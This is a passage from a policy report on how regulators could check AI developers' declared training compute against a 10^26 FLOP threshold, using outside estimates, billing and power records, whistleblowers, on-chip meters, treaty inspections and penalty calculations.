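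These estimates often rely on the developer's own figures. If a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure in its database and treats it as reliable, so a regulator that checked the developer's declaration against the database would be comparing the developer's figure with itself. The number of training tokens usually comes from the developer too. If the developer releases the model, anyone can count its parameters, but the parameters do not show how much text the model was trained on.

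When a developer discloses little, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that the new model's scores would normally require. This requires no cooperation from the developer beyond access to the model. But the estimate will be too high if the developer used unusually efficient methods or distilled the model from a larger one. A high score may therefore justify questioning the declared figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

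Epoch AI gives its compute estimates 90% confidence ranges. The best-documented estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the true figure, less certain ones within a factor of 10, and the most speculative, including the one for GPT-4, within a factor of about 31. One developer reported training a model called MedBERT for a week on a single chip but left out a small detail, the number format, that could change the estimate fourfold.

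Even with a well-documented estimate of 9×10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be from 3×10^25 to 2.7×10^26. The whole range lies above the threshold of 10^26 only if a well-documented estimate exceeds 3×10^26 or a speculative one exceeds 3.1×10^27. Outside estimates can contradict a developer that claims to be far below the threshold when it is far above, but they cannot settle a dispute over a difference of 10% or 20%.

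### Accounts, chip sales and electricity

The 30,000-chip run takes 72 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it would cost $144 million, which would stand out in most companies' accounts. An auditor who saw only the total would have to guess the hourly price to estimate chip-hours. At $3 an hour, $144 million buys 48 million chip-hours, and at $1.50 it buys 96 million. A company that spends billions on computing may also record training and customer service under the same heading. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends forensic accounting and chip tracking for finding unreported training. The two would probably work best together, since accounting shows what a company paid and tracking shows what it received.

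Industry-wide sales figures are too coarse to reveal a single run. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter. Together, those chips had the computing capacity of 2 million H100s, and the run in the example would need only 1.5% of it. Sales records for individual buyers would be more useful, but sellers rarely publish them.

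Electricity use can show how many chips a site is running. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, which gives about 1,380 watts per chip. At that rate, the 30,000 chips would draw about 41 megawatts. A power company would already meter a load that size, but it would have to share the readings with the regulator.

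A power meter cannot show what the chips were doing. Ansari notes that a climate simulation or financial modelling can produce a similar load, and found no published study of how often power readings would lead to false alarms. Power readings also cannot establish utilisation, because a chip's power draw does not rise in proportion to its speed.

### Employees who know the figure

An engineer with access to the training logs can look up the utilisation, which outsiders have to guess. A lawyer or manager may know why the company left a stage of training out of its total. Insiders like these can provide evidence of intent, which meters do not record. Only one person has to cooperate, but that person may lose their job or be sued.

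*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models in the United States, recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers in the industry. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has also urged Congress to pass legislation on whistleblower protections. The special protections in California's SB 53 cover only staff with certain safety roles.

A regulator cannot control when a whistleblower comes forward, and it learns little if nobody does. An employee may know only part of the total. For example, the engineer who ran the main training stage may not know how much compute another team used for synthetic data. Accurate figures can also stay hidden from the public for decades, as Soviet biologists' records of their country's whale catches did.

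### Meters built into chips

A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would remove much of the guesswork. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record operations, memory use and power. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's control software. Ansari considers them the weakest of three metering designs against an owner that wants a false reading.

Ansari's ratings for some of the main measures, published in April 2026, show how much of the more precise evidence is still unavailable:

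| Measure | Readiness | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now | Chip-hours that a customer bought |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | That a large cluster is running |
| Site inspections | Usable now | Which chips are in a building |
| Registry of chips | Near term | Who should have each chip |
| Location checks by software | Near term | Roughly where a chip is |
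| Metering on the chip | Needs research | How many operations a chip performed |
| Proof of training | Needs research | That a recorded process produced a model |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. If the answer arrives within one thousandth of a second, the chip cannot be more than 150 kilometres away. Setting up and running a network of these servers would cost under $1 million over several years, by one estimate. The check would help find chips that had left their registered site, but it would not measure compute.

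A more secure metering design would seal the AI chip in a case with a second processor, which would monitor everything that entered or left the chip and keep a signed count of operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a way to combine the counts from many such chips in one log without double counting. The log would also record data from outside the cluster, so that the total included earlier computation. A log covering a million sources would take up only about 30 megabytes.

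Building the meters would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. If the companies had started in April 2026, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Chips sold before then would have no such meter.

For a proof of training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector could repeat a short stretch of training and check whether it led from one copy to the next. One proposal is to run this test on computers that both sides trust, so that the developer's data stays protected and the inspector can rely on the result. The test could confirm a disclosed run, but it would not reveal a separate run that the developer had left out.

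Even a perfect count of operations would not settle which ones legally belong in the declared figure, because it would not show whether an abandoned experiment improved the final model or only taught the staff something.

Ansari argues that such hardware can deter companies without being impossible to defeat, as long as tampering costs more than compliance. Governments can afford to attack almost any chip, so in their case the aim is for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find. In the condition B > pF + c, a sealed meter raises both the cost of lying (c) and the chance of detection (p).

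### Can a very large run stay hidden?

All these checks are easier if a regulator already knows who is training large models. Many researchers think very large runs are hard to hide because they need a great deal of power and many advanced chips, which few factories make. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) put the power demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing capacity.

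Newer training methods weaken this argument because they need much less communication between chips, so the chips no longer have to be in one building. Kryś and colleagues report that several companies have already trained leading models across more than one data centre. Companies have a lawful reason to do this, because the power available at a single site is limited. Start-ups have also trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 6×10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26.

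Researchers disagree about how well regulators could keep up. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* examines developers that divide or modify their work to avoid regulation, and concludes that cloud providers could probably detect them. Kryś and colleagues expect this to be difficult unless providers share information, and think that work on customer checks and monitoring is too slow. Both views can be right, since a feasible method may go unused. A study by RAND, a research organisation, modelled the contest between developers and those trying to detect them as a game. According to Ansari, the study recommends combining compute measurements with checks on customers' identities.

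Smaller capable models are a more serious problem for the threshold itself. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years at the slow end, or about seven months at the fast end. A regulator might then detect every run above 10^26 FLOP and still miss models as capable as those that led lawmakers to set the threshold.

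Kryś and colleagues point out that training across several sites changes where the computation happens but not how much a developer needs, so the companies with the most chips should stay ahead. A prominent company would therefore find it hard to conceal that it was training one of the world's largest models. A regulator is more likely to miss a lesser-known developer whose model is a year or two behind the largest ones but still dangerous.

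### Checking compute under a treaty

Governments that agreed to limit training would have to check one another as well as their own companies. Barnett describes a proposed agreement under which countries would ban training above a set amount of compute and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory and let other countries verify all this.

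MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that countries register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This limit is very low, since 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. It is low partly because many small clusters might work together. But a lower limit brings more sites under the rule, which makes inspection more expensive and more intrusive.

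Inspectors could visit declared data centres now, since counting chips requires no new technology. They could not watch every site all the time, and the tools for continuous monitoring, such as secure meters, are the least ready. Barnett suggests that countries that did not trust the meters could, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm it. Those countries would then lose the income from running existing models on the chips.

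Military sites are another obstacle, because a country with no secret training programme might still refuse to let a rival search its bases. Governments would have to consent, as they do with the stronger nuclear inspection rules.

### Acting on a mismatch

A second compute figure deters misreporting only if someone compares it with the declared one and acts on the difference. California does not require developers to declare a figure, so officials there would have little to compare. A cloud provider's records could suggest that the law covered a developer that had reported nothing, but an official would still have to request those records and the attorney general would have to bring a case.

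Suppose a state required developers to declare a compute figure, and officials could detect 80% of false figures from cloud records but pursued only one in 20 of the mismatches they found. The chance of punishment would be 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. If the maximum penalty were $1 million, a developer that saved $20 million by misreporting would face an expected penalty of at most $40,000. Pursuing every mismatch would raise that to $800,000, still far too little to offset the $20 million saved.

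Officials would also need a rule for cases where the evidence allows for a total on either side of the threshold, as it does for the 30,000-chip run. Fining the developer would be unfair because its figure may be right, but accepting the figure would reward any developer that declared a total just below the threshold. A legislature could instead presume that such a developer is covered unless it produces its utilisation logs. An honest developer could then settle the matter with logs it probably already has, although the regulator would need a way to check that they were genuine and complete.
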